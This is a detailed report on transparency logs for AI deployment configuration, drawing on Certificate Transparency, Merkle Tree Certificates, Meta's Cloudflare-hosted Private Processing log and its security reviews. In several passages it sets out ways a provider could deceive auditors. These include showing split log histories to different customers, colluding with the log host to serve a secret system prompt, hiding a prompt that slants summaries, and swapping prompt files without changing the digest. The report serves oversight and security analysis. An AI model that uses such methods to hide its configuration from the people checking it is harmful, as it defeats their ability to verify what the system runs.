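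Newer witnesses use lists from witness-network.org, a shared site where a log's operator applies once. The witnesses fetch updates automatically, some every few minutes, so Fernhill would not have to negotiate with each witness's operator. Witnesses that use these lists include those run by Google's TrustFabric team, the network operator IPng Networks and Geomys, which describes its own in *The Navigli Staging Witness*. Most of them are staging witnesses, which resemble the real service but exist mainly for testing.

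| Operator | What it runs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Google | One development and one staging witness; a production witness is in preparation | Best effort; nobody is on call |
| IPng Networks | One testing and one staging witness; a production witness has no launch date | Best effort; support until December 2029 |
| Geomys | One staging witness | Likely to have bugs; nobody is on call |
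| Glasklar, Mullvad and Tillitis | The three production witnesses in Sigsum's policy | One parent company for all three |

A witness has enough capacity to serve thousands of logs. IPng Networks limits its staging witness to 100 requests per second and has tested it at 600 requests per second with 50,000 logs. At 100 requests per second, a witness could renew its cosignature every minute for 6,000 logs.

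Reliability is less certain. None of these three operators publicly guarantees uptime, though Google invites anyone who wants a service agreement to get in touch. Geomys runs its witness on the same machine as its production certificate logs and keeps the witness's key in software. The witnesses also share some code, since IPng uses the OmniWitness software from Google's team.

If an outage left a new entry short of its quorum of cosignatures, customers' software would reject it. For this reason, one of Sigsum's test policies requires only two cosignatures out of three. Syta and colleagues suggest that a phone could require many cosignatures for an automatic update but few or none for one the owner installs by hand. The hospital could likewise let an administrator approve an urgent filter change before all the witnesses had signed.

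Stolen keys are another danger, so many operators keep important keys in a hardware module that never reveals them. But an intruder on the attached computer can still make the module sign anything. *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey* (Möller, 2025) describes a prototype for log operators that signs a new checkpoint only if given a valid consistency proof from the previous one. The process takes about 0.7 seconds. Möller had no prototype for witnesses at the time. Witnesses need more speed because they track many logs.

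A provider starting now could get cosignatures from four separate owners in the table, but only one of them runs witnesses meant for production. That is enough for a trial, but I hesitate to call it enough for a hospital contract.

### A witness cannot tell whether an entry is true

Witnesses never read entries, so all five would sign the checkpoint that includes d3 even if Fernhill were running the weaker filter 7. Their timestamps can also make a missing entry harder to suspect. If Fernhill switches to filter 9 without logging the change, it can resubmit its four-entry checkpoint every hour and collect fresh timestamps. These show only that the log has not grown, but a customer could easily mistake them for proof that the configuration has not changed.

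Witnesses do make it harder to lie to one customer. To convince the hospital that it has the stricter filter, Fernhill has to put that claim in the log that everyone can read, where its own engineers or another customer who has tested the filter may recognise it as false. Fernhill could add a separate entry that applies only to the hospital, but monitors would see it too and could ask the hospital about it.

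This works only if somebody reads the log. In Sigsum's usual case, that can be the software developer, who has good reason to look for signatures she never made. Fernhill's own monitoring would also catch a thief or a rogue employee who used its key. But that monitoring wouldn't help customers if Fernhill's management were responsible for the false entry, so the customers, a regulator or a research group would have to run their own monitor.

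Customers still need attestation to connect the log with what is running. If a provider combined outside witnesses with a device check like Apple's, customers' devices would reject any server whose software was not in the single log that everyone sees. Changes made through runtime settings could still escape both checks.

Witnesses also cannot restore a log, because nobody can reconstruct an entry from a checkpoint. If Fernhill takes its log offline during a dispute, the cosignatures prove that four entries existed, but the text of d3 survives only if a customer, a monitor or a mirror saved it.

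## What has Certificate Transparency shown about independent log operators?

Fernhill could also hand the whole log to an outside operator. Issuers of website certificates have done this for more than a decade under a system called Certificate Transparency, which offers more evidence than any other about how independent operators behave.

The organisations that issue these certificates, known as certificate authorities, can issue one for almost any site, so an attacker who tricks or hacks an authority can impersonate a bank. Public logs give the bank a chance to find the false certificate. *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again* describes the process:

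1. The authority drafts a "precertificate" with the details of the certificate it intends to issue.
2. It submits the draft to several logs.
3. Each log's operator returns a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed period.
4. The authority embeds these promises in the finished certificate.
5. The browser checks them when it loads the site, and rejects the certificate if there are too few.

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires signed promises from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three for a longer one. At least two of the logs must have different operators. At least one must still be in good standing when the browser checks, but Google may have retired the others since they signed. Chrome stops enforcing these rules if it has not received an updated list of logs for 70 days, because it might otherwise reject certificates that rely on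 logs too new to be on its list.

Certificate authorities could once leave a certificate out of the logs if they accepted that Chrome would reject it. According to DigiCert's *Logging public TLS/SSL certificates in to public CT logs*, Google now requires authorities to log every certificate, and DigiCert, one of the largest authorities, has allowed no exceptions since 1 June 2026.

### Who runs the logs, and on what terms

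In *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, Acer (October 2025) thanked eight operators: Cloudflare, DigiCert, Geomys, Google, IPng Networks, Let's Encrypt, Sectigo and TrustAsia. They vary greatly in size. IPng Networks names just three people as the operators of its logs.

Acer sums up Google's requirements as 99% availability, 100% correctness and "101% communication". An availability of 99% allows about seven hours of downtime a month. Google used to measure availability only for requests for the latest checkpoint, so a log could meet the requirement while failing to deliver entries or proofs. *Announcing new availability monitoring and requirements for logs trusted by Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, October 2023) set out a plan to apply the 99% requirement to nearly every type of request.

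Under its *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, Google tests each log before accepting it and keeps querying it afterwards. It checks that the log only grows and that its contents are consistent "from every point of view". Google therefore makes the comparison that Fernhill's hospital had no reason to make. It can also remove any log at any time, for any reason.

### What counts as independent

When there were few operators, Google required every certificate to carry a promise from one of its own logs. *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) explains that when outsiders run all the logs, Google can submit test certificates and see whether they appear, but malicious operators could pass every test and still conspire to hide one real certificate. While the rule was in force, such a conspiracy would have needed Google's help.

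The rule also made Google's logs a single point of failure. Google dropped the rule for certificates issued from 15 April 2022. By then Chrome was auditing promises another way, by checking whether certificates that browsers had encountered were in the logs.

Google now relies largely on log operators' own statements that they are independent. A new operator asserts by applying that it is organisationally independent of all existing operators, and it must tell Google if that changes. Chrome then treats two operators as distinct if they have separate entries in Google's list.

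The rule does not separate operators from issuers. Five of the eight operators that Acer thanked also issue certificates. In April 2026, Valsorda (2026) published data on whose promises the authorities embed in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*. Sectigo used one of Google's logs and one of its own, and DigiCert used only Google's logs and its own. If an authority supplies one of the two promises itself, it needs only one other operator's help to hide a certificate, although Chrome's audits might still expose it.

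Of the authorities in Valsorda's data, only Let's Encrypt spread its certificates evenly across the usable logs. The others' uneven distribution seems to be partly due to Google's old requirement to use at least one Google log. Four years after Google dropped that requirement, an engineer at Google's own certificate authority replied that its submission software still needed an update to reflect the change.

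Separate companies may also run the same program. Suvorov (2026), in *Static CT Logs*, found that most logs of the newer type used one of two software packages, Sunlight or TesseraCT. When Google first accepted the newer logs, it also required a promise from a log of the older type. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, explained that this was partly because several logs running untested software might fail together. In November 2025 he proposed dropping the requirement, and Google's current policy no longer contains it. In September 2025, IPng Networks had retired a log because a bug in TesseraCT put wrong data into the log's tree.

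Sometimes there is hardly any choice of log operator. In *Call for 2027 Log Shards*, Stradling (November 2025) pointed out to Apple that the only logs Apple then listed as usable for certificates expiring in 2027 belonged to Sectigo.

### How logs have failed

Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025. Sixteen of them were fatal to the log.

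| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| The operator never added a certificate it had promised to add | 6 | 6 |
| The operator added certificates late | 5 | 0 |
| The log was down for several days | 5 | 3 |
| The operator signed checkpoints that contradict each other | 4 | 4 |
| Lost data, an inconsistent entry, an exposed key (one each) | 3 | 3 |

Most of the failures came from unsuitable databases, or from software that accepted certificates faster than it could add them to the tree. Four have no established cause, but Ayer thinks the same software problem probably explains them. None of the known causes was cheating by an operator.

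Contradictory checkpoints are also the evidence of a split view, but Ayer traces three of those four cases to mistakes. In 2016 an operator reused its log's key for a test log. In 2017 another botched a recovery from a database problem. In 2020 an operator connected a test log to the live log's storage. If Fernhill were caught with two contradictory checkpoints, it could therefore claim, perhaps truthfully, that they were an accident.

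O'Brien (2020) wrote in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* that Google treats nearly every log incident as if it were deliberate, because Chrome cannot tell deliberate misbehaviour from accidental. He was announcing Google's response to an attack on 2 May 2020, in which intruders broke into a DigiCert log through newly disclosed flaws in Salt, a program for managing servers. The intruders might have obtained the log's signing key, which would have let them sign promises to include certificates that never entered the log. DigiCert (2020) did not believe that anyone had misused the key, but Google still retired the log.

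No website became unreachable, because every certificate with a promise from this log had at least one more from a log in good standing. If Google had stopped counting the log's old promises, millions of certificates would have failed. Google also accepted promises made in the day or so after the break-in, until DigiCert stopped taking new entries. When a reader questioned this, O'Brien answered that an earlier cut-off would have broken legitimate certificates without protecting anyone, because every certificate still needed a promise from an intact log.

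A single wrong bit ended another DigiCert log, Yeti 2022, in the summer of 2021. The bit flipped in the stored hash of one entry, and DigiCert then signed a root computed from the damaged hash. In Fernhill's tree, this would be like flipping one bit of L1 before calculating R4. Nobody can find an entry that hashes to the damaged value, so no inclusion proof for d1 will ever work. Restoring the correct L1 would change the root and contradict a checkpoint the operator has already signed. DigiCert therefore had no honest way to repair Yeti 2022. Ayer attributes two of the 23 failures to cosmic rays, particles from space that can flip a bit in a computer's memory.

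DigiCert lost three more logs in March 2025. Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, reports that the database behind one of them, Nessie2025, could perform 10,000 operations per second but needed at least 20,000. Certificates were still missing from the tree days after DigiCert had accepted them. On 17 March, Google wrote to DigiCert about missed deadlines. DigiCert's own systems sent warnings about Nessie2025 from 20 March, but nobody acted on them until 31 March. DigiCert blamed "alert fatigue", gaps in training and unclear ownership. Chrome's audits of certificates in use also kept finding certificates that the other two logs had failed to add as promised. Google could not quickly replace the lost capacity, because testing a new log and getting it into browsers takes around 100 days.

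The closures of January 2026 were planned, but one was poorly coordinated. Geomys switched off a log at the end of its working life while Chrome still listed it as usable, and Ayer objected to this in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (2026).

Independent operators have a poor record of keeping individual logs running but, as far as anyone can tell, a good record of honesty. Certificates kept working when logs failed because they did not depend on a single log.

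### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

A log that works correctly is still of little use if nobody reads it. Cloudflare runs a service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not trust Fina, but Windows did. The certificates were in public logs, but nobody reported the problem until September 2025.

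Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them. Cloudflare was about as well placed as any company to notice them, because it runs logs, sells customers alerts about new certificates, and knew it had not asked for these. But it later acknowledged that its own monitoring had failed to raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses.

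These entries also contained 1.1.1.1 in plain text. Fernhill's entries are mostly hashes, so a wrong one would be even harder to notice.

### The web's next system puts the issuer in charge of the log

Google is now developing a system in which each certificate authority runs its own log, because signatures designed to resist quantum computers are much larger than the ones websites use today. A future quantum computer could forge the current ones. According to *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), one of the new signatures takes 2,420 bytes, while a current one can take 64. An authority's signature and two promises from logs would add 7,260 bytes to a connection.

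Their document is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. The fifth revision appeared in July 2026 and expires in January 2027, and its contents may still change. It describes these steps:

1. A website asks for a certificate, and the authority checks that the request is genuine.
2. The authority adds an entry to its own log and signs a checkpoint.
3. It sends the new state of the log to cosigners, which may be witnesses or mirrors.
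4. The authority assembles the certificate from the entry, an inclusion proof and the cosignatures.

Nobody has to promise to log an entry in this design, because the entry must be in the log before the certificate can exist. If the authority's software loses an entry on the way to the log, the website waits longer for its certificate. *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)* (Benjamin, 2025) points out that under the present system, the same fault leaves a valid certificate in use that no monitor can see. By Ayer's count, six logs failed because of that fault.

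The change would also prevent some disputes. *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature* (Ayer, May 2026) reported entries whose timestamps implied that a log had added them late. The operator replied that it had never sent out promises to add them, in which case it had broken no rule.

Ben Laurie, a co-author of the existing specification for certificate logs, objected that an authority could not issue certificates while its log was down. He would let each authority run several cheap, unreliable logs and use whichever were working. Benjamin replied that authorities could run more than one log if they needed to, and that mirrors could answer requests from the public instead. That would leave slow issuance, which he considers an ordinary engineering problem.

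Google still had to decide whose cosignatures Chrome would demand. In October 2025 DeBlasio (2025), in *Merkle Tree Certificates*, listed four options.

| Option | Cosignatures needed besides the authority's | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the present rule | Two outside mirrors | Closest to current practice |
| Count the authority as a mirror | One outside mirror | Authorities must publish their logs |
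| Rely on Chrome | Chrome's own | Smallest certificates, but no independent mirrors |
| Rely on browser makers | One or two from their mirrors | No independent mirrors |

Google has provisionally chosen to count the certificate authority as a mirror. In *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like*, DeBlasio (2026) wrote in April that Chrome would require cosignatures from the authority and from a mirror run by a different organisation. Companies have little incentive to run a log, so enough log capacity has been hard to find for years. Google therefore expects the authorities to run mirrors for one another, at least at first.

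Clements (2026), in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, applies the same rule to a test programme and asks every participant to contribute a mirror. For real use, Google plans to invite established log operators in the first quarter of 2027 and open the system to other authorities in the third quarter, according to its *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026). Google also hopes that continuous public monitoring can replace authorities' current annual audits.

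A mirror stores the log's entries and serves them to anyone who asks, which a witness does not. One outside cosignature may therefore be enough if it comes from a mirror, even though Fernhill's customers demanded three out of five in the earlier example. Say the hospital accepts any checkpoint that either of two mirrors, M1 and M2, has cosigned. Fernhill sends M1 the public history, with root R4, and M2 the hospital's version, with root R4′. Both mirrors sign, since both versions properly extend R3, and the hospital accepts the false entry d3′. But M2 now holds d3′, so a monitor that reads both mirrors finds two contradictory histories. A witness would have signed R4′ without ever seeing d3′. To keep the deception hidden, Fernhill would need M2 to conceal the entry, or would have to hope that no monitor reads M2. Fernhill could not make the entries disappear by taking its own log offline,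 because the mirrors would still have them.

### What carries over to AI configuration

Certificate authorities log what they issue because Chrome rejects certificates that lack the required promises. Nobody has that power over an AI provider. If the hospital's software refuses an answer because fern-3's configuration is not in an accepted log, the hospital loses the answer and Fernhill loses very little. A group of large customers could require logging in their contracts, or a cloud company that resells several providers' models could insist on it. Whoever did so would also have to take on Google's other tasks, such as listing the acceptable logs, testing them continuously and dropping those that fail. Google's security engineers do this work on rotation and aim to respond to incidents within 24 hours.

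Dropping a log causes disruption unless someone has prepared for it. If Fernhill recorded its configuration in one outside log and that log failed, its customers would have to choose between losing the service and using it unchecked. Fernhill could avoid this by submitting each entry to two operators, or by having mirrors of the log. Its customers' software would need a rule like Chrome's, under which old entries in a retired log still count if a log in good standing also has them.

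The volume of entries would cause Fernhill little trouble. At ten changes a day, it would take about 240,000 years to reach the roughly 880 million entries Nessie2025 had when it failed. At that rate, an operator can easily follow Ayer's main recommendation, which is to sign and store the new checkpoint before acknowledging an entry. But reused keys, mix-ups with test systems and flipped bits can happen at any volume, so customers should decide in advance how they will treat contradictory checkpoints that the operator blames on an accident. Google retires the log whether or not the cause was accidental, which is harsh but avoids disputes about motives that outsiders can't resolve.

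The new certificate system also weakens the case for requiring someone other than Fernhill to run the log. Chrome's engineers know the record of outside operators better than almost anyone, and they are content to let certificate issuers keep their own logs as long as another organisation holds a copy. This is only moderate evidence for AI deployment logs, because signature sizes and a shortage of operators drove the decision more than anything learned about trust, and because issuers will still answer to Chrome, while AI deployment has no equivalent of the browser.

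AI providers could mirror one another's logs, as the authorities are to do. A rival would have a motive to report a contradiction and already has the technical staff to find one. But there are only a few large providers, and each might hesitate to accuse a company whose cosignature it needs. Fernhill would also be especially reluctant to let a rival see the timing of its releases.

The logs are easier to read because there are few providers. If ten providers each made ten changes a day, they would produce a hundred entries, which one person could read in a morning. But to check the hashes, that person would need access to the prompts and filters that were hashed.

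## How does WhatsApp's AI service use an outside log operator?

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them. This makes it hard to offer AI features such as summaries of unread messages, because the language models they need are too large to run on a phone. To offer these features, Meta built Private Processing, a set of protected servers meant to handle the messages without letting Meta see them. As with Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the phone sends a request only to a server that can prove its software is in a log. Apple keeps its own log, but Meta has Cloudflare keep the one for Private Processing.

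Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025; third version dated 20 October 2026) describes the service's design. A request goes first to an orchestrator, which coordinates the work, and then to a predictor, which runs the language model. Both run in virtual machines (simulated computers inside real ones) whose memory the processor encrypts, so Meta's engineers should be unable to read it even though they control the rest of the computer. Another company, Fastly, relays the phone's connection request and removes its internet address, which makes it hard for Meta to single out one user.

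### The path of a new system prompt

Suppose Meta rewrites the system prompt that tells the model how to summarise a long chat. The white paper gives Meta's side of the release process, and Cloudflare's *Key Transparency Auditor*, the documentation of the logging service, gives Cloudflare's:

1. Meta archives the new prompt.
2. It computes the prompt's digest (another word for hash) and sends this to Cloudflare with the next number in the sequence. Cloudflare calls these numbers epochs. If the previous prompt was epoch 41, the new one is epoch 42.
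3. Cloudflare checks that the number follows the last one and that the digest is new. It adds the time, signs the result and returns the signature.
4. Meta stores the digest and the signature with the prompt.
5. When a new orchestrator starts, the host computer passes it the prompt and the signature. Software inside the virtual machine hashes the prompt and checks that Cloudflare signed this hash.
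6. A phone asks to connect and sends a random number. The orchestrator replies with an attestation that covers the random number, the software it started with, and Cloudflare's signatures for whatever it has loaded since, including the prompt.
7. The phone checks all of this and only then sends the chat.

The random number stops a server from replaying an old attestation. The phone also checks that each signature belongs to the right part of the log, that it has not expired, and that Meta has not withdrawn the item.

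The processor measures the software that starts the virtual machine, but does not hash the prompt itself. That software checks the prompt and adds Cloudflare's signature to a bundle of evidence, and the processor then signs a hash of the bundle. A mistake in the software could therefore let the wrong prompt through, and Meta's reviewers found such a mistake. The phone also relies on the orchestrator to check the predictor, which holds the model.

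Meta can't change the prompt without logging the change, because phones would refuse to connect. This goes further than Apple's log of code, since a new prompt needs an entry even if no program changes. But Cloudflare never receives the prompt, so its signature shows only that someone with Meta's credentials submitted this digest at this time, not whether the prompt is accurate, fair or safe.

### What goes into the log

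Meta sorts the logged items, which it calls artifacts, into five types:

| Artifact type | Status |
|---|---|
| Binaries (programs and system images) | Auditable |
| Revocation lists | Auditable |
| Authorised host identities | Auditable |
| Models | Private |
| System prompts | Private |

Meta releases auditable artifacts to "eligible researchers", who can inspect them and run them in conditions close to the real service. Outsiders get only the digests of models and system prompts, though hired reviewers may see the contents under confidentiality agreements.

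Each artifact goes into a namespace, which is a separately numbered series of entries. As of October 2026 there were twelve, all with names that begin with "prod.pc.":

| Rest of the name | Contents |
|---|---|
| orchestrator.cvm | Base system image of the orchestrator |
| orchestrator.container | The orchestrator program |
| orchestrator.prompt | System prompts |
| orchestrator.integrity_rules | Thresholds for integrity checks |
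| orchestrator.soma_blobs | Integrity database |
| orchestrator.trending_topics | List of trending topics |
| predictor.cvm | Base system image of the predictor |
| predictor.container | The program that runs the model |
| predictor.llm | The language model |
| predictor.cache | Stored low-level code that the model uses |
| revocation_list | Withdrawn artifacts |
| vcek_cert | Certificates of individual processors |

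This is close to a full configuration log. It covers the weights, prompts and code, and the integrity rules probably perform some of the functions of Fernhill's filter. No namespace is specifically for sampling settings, but Meta might keep them in one of the containers. If so, changing them would change that container's digest.

How long a signature stays valid depends on how often Meta expects to replace the artifact. Meta updates the base system images weekly, so their signatures last for weeks, while those for models last for months.

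Meta can also withdraw an artifact early by putting it on the revocation list. It publishes a new list every three hours, and Cloudflare's signature on each list lasts 24 hours. The phone gets the list from the server it is checking, so a malicious server could keep sending the last list from before the withdrawal until its signature expired. The phone would then accept the withdrawn artifact for up to a day.

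The log does not fully show which prompt was in use on a given date. If Meta went back from the prompt in epoch 42 to the one in epoch 41, it would not need a new entry, because phones accept any prompt with a valid signature, not just the latest one. Meta could not log the old prompt again unchanged, because Cloudflare rejects a digest it has already signed, but changing one character would produce a new digest that Cloudflare would accept. Meta could also revoke each prompt when it introduces the next, and the public revocation list would then show when each one went out of use. However, the white paper presents revocation as a remedy for accidental releases, not as a routine step.

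### What outsiders can look up

Cloudflare calls its service an "Auditor", though the service does not read the contents behind the hashes. Cloudflare developed it to check logs of encryption keys for messaging apps, and its documentation treats the customer as the log's operator. In Private Processing, however, Cloudflare holds the signing key and answers the public's queries, so here it counts as the log operator.

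Only Meta can add entries to its namespaces, but anyone can request an entry by its namespace and epoch. Cloudflare returns the time, the digest and the signature. A researcher could request every epoch of the prompt namespace and learn when and how often Meta changes its prompts. Even one change a week would add only 52 entries a year, so it would be easy to keep a complete copy. Cloudflare also lists namespaces, but only the public ones. Cloudflare's *Monitor the Auditor* describes a free tool, Plexi, that checks the signatures on the researcher's own computer.

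Researchers can also use Meta's *mbt*, a command-line program for checking artifacts against the log. For each entry, it:

1. fetches Meta's copy of the record and downloads the artifact;
2. hashes the artifact and compares the result with the recorded digest;
3. checks Cloudflare's signature;
4. compares Meta's record with the one that Cloudflare holds.

It can check up to 200 entries in one run. The worked example in its instructions uses the log of keys for encrypted WhatsApp backups, not the Private Processing log. To check a system prompt, a researcher could compare the two companies' records but would have no prompt to hash.

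Neither tool shows what a particular phone received. To see that, the user can export a transparency report from WhatsApp. It lists the requests, the digests of shared data that the server had loaded, and Cloudflare's signature with its namespace, time and epoch. The user can then check whether the digests match those for the same epoch in the public log. However, WhatsApp leaves these reports off by default, and they include the user's messages, so few people are likely to send one to a researcher.

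### What Meta could do alone

Meta cannot get a phone to accept an unlogged program or prompt without also changing the app. But Meta writes the app, whose code contains Cloudflare's public key, so an update could replace the key or remove the check. Researchers who reverse-engineer the app might notice.

Meta could more easily put something harmful in the log and count on nobody noticing. Cloudflare would sign the digest of a malicious program as readily as that of a good one. Researchers could find the problem once Meta released the program, but when another company tells Meta about a security flaw in confidence, Meta may withhold the corrected software from researchers, typically for up to 90 days and sometimes longer. The signature on a base system image lasts only a few weeks, so an image could enter service and expire before any outside researcher saw it.

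Meta doesn't have to wait for a confidential security fix to hide a change to a prompt. Suppose that in epoch 42 it instructs the model to leave criticism of Meta out of its summaries. Every check would pass, and the public log would show only a new digest. A user might notice the slant in the summaries, but the log would not help explain it.

### What Cloudflare could do alone

A dishonest Cloudflare employee could sign the digest of a malicious program without Meta's knowledge. That alone would achieve little, because phones would still send their requests to Meta's servers. Phones encrypt their connection requests with a key whose private half only Meta's gateway holds, so the employee would also need access to Meta's network.

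Cloudflare could also publish an entry that Meta never submitted. Fernhill signs its own entries, so it cannot plausibly disown them. Cloudflare's interface uses a certificate to confirm that a submission comes from Meta, then takes a number and a digest, but the published record carries Cloudflare's signature and not Meta's. If researchers found a suspicious digest, Meta could say that Cloudflare had made it up, and the public record would not show who was right. Meta has fixed this for the backup keys by adding its own signature on top of Cloudflare's, and it could do the same for Private Processing.

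Cloudflare has more power to stop the service than to corrupt it. If it refused to sign anything, Meta could not release new software, and the latest revocation list would expire 21 to 24 hours later. Phones require a valid list, so they would then reject every server. Meta could restore the service by updating the app, but the update would have to reach every phone. Meta would also have to update the app on every phone if someone stole Cloudflare's key.

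### What the two could do together

Meta and Cloudflare could work together to give some phones a secret prompt. Cloudflare would sign the prompt's digest as epoch 42, for example, while the public log showed a different digest for that epoch. The phone would accept the secret prompt because it checks Cloudflare's signature but not the public log. The two companies would probably also need Fastly's help to choose which users received the prompt.

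One Cloudflare employee who can use the signing key and one Meta engineer who can deploy software might be enough to do this, without the agreement of either company's leaders.

The form of the log makes such a deception easier to hide. Meta describes it as "a simple log maintained by a third party", not a Merkle tree. A false entry in Fernhill's Merkle tree changed every later root, but each epoch in Cloudflare's log is independent of the others. The two companies could lie about epoch 42 and return to the public version at epoch 43, and no later entry would reveal the lie.

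Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, a security review by the firm Trail of Bits, suggested linking the epochs. Let T42 be the digest of the prompt at epoch 42, and let D41 be a running digest of everything up to epoch 41. Each new running digest would include the one before it:

```
Public:    D42  = H(D41 ‖ T42)      D43  = H(D42 ‖ T43)
Secret:    D42′ = H(D41 ‖ T42′)     D43′ = H(D42′ ‖ T43)
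```

D43 and D43′ differ even though both histories have the same prompt at epoch 43. Two people could then compare their entire histories by comparing one hash, instead of comparing every epoch as they must now.

Linking the epochs would not by itself alert a phone, because someone still has to make the comparison. For the longer term, Hess and colleagues recommended a Merkle tree, which would also let outside witnesses check each update with a short proof. Meta replied that cheating already required two separate parties, and that future versions would rely on cryptographic checks instead of trust in any one outside company. The October 2026 white paper still describes the simple log.

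Even in its current form, the log can provide evidence of cheating. Epoch numbers have no gaps, so a secret entry has to use a number that the public log has used or will eventually reach. Anyone who obtained Cloudflare's signatures for both the secret and public entries could show that it had signed different digests for the same epoch. But the secret entry's signature might exist only in the memory of a few phones and in Meta's systems.

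This arrangement is better than a log that Meta runs alone, because Meta would need help from someone at another company to forge an entry. It is weaker than a provider's log with a quorum of witnesses, because the phone requires only one company's signature. Meta also chose that company and wrote its key into the app, so users can't set their own trust policy.

### What the security reviews found

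Meta hired two firms to examine Private Processing before launch. NCC Group's *Public Report*, published on 27 August 2025, describes a review of the message summaries. The review began in late January, took 115 person-days over the first half of the year, and involved specialists in cryptography, hardware and machine learning. The report's summary gives the scope of the work but not the results.

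The Trail of Bits team had six consultants, who spent 12 engineer-weeks on the system in February 2025. They had the source code and access to working machines. They came back in April and May to see what Meta had fixed, and the final report followed on 26 August. Of their 28 findings, they rated eight as high in severity. By the end of May, Meta had resolved 16 of the 28 and partly resolved four more. Six findings concern the log:

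| Finding | Severity | Status in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Phones and servers ignored the namespace | High | Resolved |
| Outsiders could not rebuild the system images | High | Partly resolved |
| The service started even if a private artifact failed its check | Low | Resolved |
| Digests of private artifacts left out the file names | Low | Unresolved |
| Signatures never expired | Informational | Resolved |
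| The log depended on Cloudflare's honesty | Informational | Unresolved |

The namespace flaw would have made the log nearly useless. Phones accepted Cloudflare's signature without checking which of Meta's logs it came from. Meta also had test logs, which had few access controls and no monitoring. An engineer could have put a malicious image in one of these and used it to serve real users, and researchers watching the main log would not have seen it. Meta fixed this by giving phones a list of trusted namespaces. Hess and colleagues noted that a phone could still accept the wrong kind of server as long as its namespace was on the list. Under the 2026 design, phones accept only the namespaces of the intended server.

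The problem with rebuilding the images is harder to solve. Like Apple's builds, Meta's were not fully reproducible, so researchers had to search the finished program for hidden changes. Hess and colleagues give the example of an engineer who alters the program that starts the virtual machine so that it compares only the first four bytes of a 32-byte hash. The altered image enters the log as usual and behaves normally in tests. Four bytes have only about 4.3 billion possible values, so the engineer can use a computer to quickly construct a malicious file that passes the weakened comparison. Meta responded with automated builds and stricter internal records, which make it harder for one engineer to do this unnoticed but do not protect users from Meta itself.

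Two of the low-rated findings are directly relevant to system prompts. When the reviewers altered a private artifact so it no longer matched its logged digest, the check reported an error, but the AI service started anyway. The settings required the check to run before the service started, but did not block the service if the check failed. A phone could not have detected this. Meta corrected the settings, and another test showed that the service no longer started after a failed check.

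The other flaw lets Meta swap prompts without changing the digest. A private artifact is a folder of files. Meta's software hashed each file, put the hashes in order of file name and hashed the resulting list, but it left out the names themselves. Suppose the folder holds one prompt for long chats and another for short ones:

| | First file | Second file |
|---|---|---|
| Logged version | summarize_long_conversations: "LONG PROMPT" | summarize_short_conversations: "SHORT PROMPT" |
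| Altered version | ignored: "LONG PROMPT" | summarize_long_conversations: "SHORT PROMPT" |

Both versions have the digest H(H("LONG PROMPT") ‖ H("SHORT PROMPT")). The altered version summarises long chats with the prompt for short ones, and the log shows no change. An engineer could also add a harmful prompt under a file name that the software ignores, so that reviewers pay it little attention, and rename the file later. Hess and colleagues recommended hashing the folder as a single package that includes the file names. Meta answered that private artifacts cannot run code and that its internal controls make the attack less feasible. These protections may be enough for the messages, but a configuration log also has to establish which prompt the model used. The review's opening summary counts this flaw as resolved, but the detailed results list it as unresolved.

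Without expiry dates, someone could have brought back an old image after researchers had published a way to break into it. Meta set a three-week limit for system images, although Hess and colleagues had suggested 24 hours.

Another high-severity finding was that phones checked whether a server had a genuine AMD processor but not whether the processor belonged to Meta. An attacker who had physically extracted the secret key from any such chip could have forged attestations. In response, Meta began publishing a digest of each processor's certificate in Cloudflare's log. The reviewers called this a partial fix because outsiders can't tell from a certificate whether someone has tampered with the chip.

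Trail of Bits did not examine Cloudflare's software, and it left collusion between Cloudflare and Meta out of scope. It rated the log's dependence on Cloudflare's honesty as only informational for that reason, not because it thought collusion would do little harm.

Since the reviews, Meta has also started running its main programs in containers, isolated compartments inside the virtual machine, so that it can update a program without replacing the whole image. In early 2025 this was only a proposal. Hess and colleagues warned that a malicious program that broke out of its container could make the virtual machine report a false digest for it. Meta has since adopted some of their advice and now checks each container's signature before loading it. A program that did break out could report the digest of a harmless program that Cloudflare had signed, and the phone would accept it.

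## Could a regulator host the log?

Meta voluntarily decided to log its prompts and chose Cloudflare to host the log. A provider that doesn't want a log can usually avoid having one, because few customers are large enough to insist on it. A regulator could require a log and could also host it, as Cloudflare does for Meta.

### What the EU's AI Act requires now

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or border control. Article 12 requires providers to build these systems to record events automatically. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text. Under Article 19, providers themselves must keep any logs under their control for at least six months.

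The Act says little about what these logs must contain. They must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help people monitor the system in use. The Act gives a detailed list only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result.

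These logs mainly record what a system did, not how it was configured. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, they typically hold inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors. If a software firm built a recruitment tool on fern-3, the tool's log might list "fern-3" as the model version both before and after Fernhill replaced the safety filter.

Articles 11 to 20 also require a provider to have procedures for managing modifications, keep its technical documentation up to date, and hold that documentation for the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. But they do not require a dated, append-only list of configuration changes. Nor do they require hashes or outside signatures that would reveal whether a provider had rewritten an old document before an inspector asked for it.

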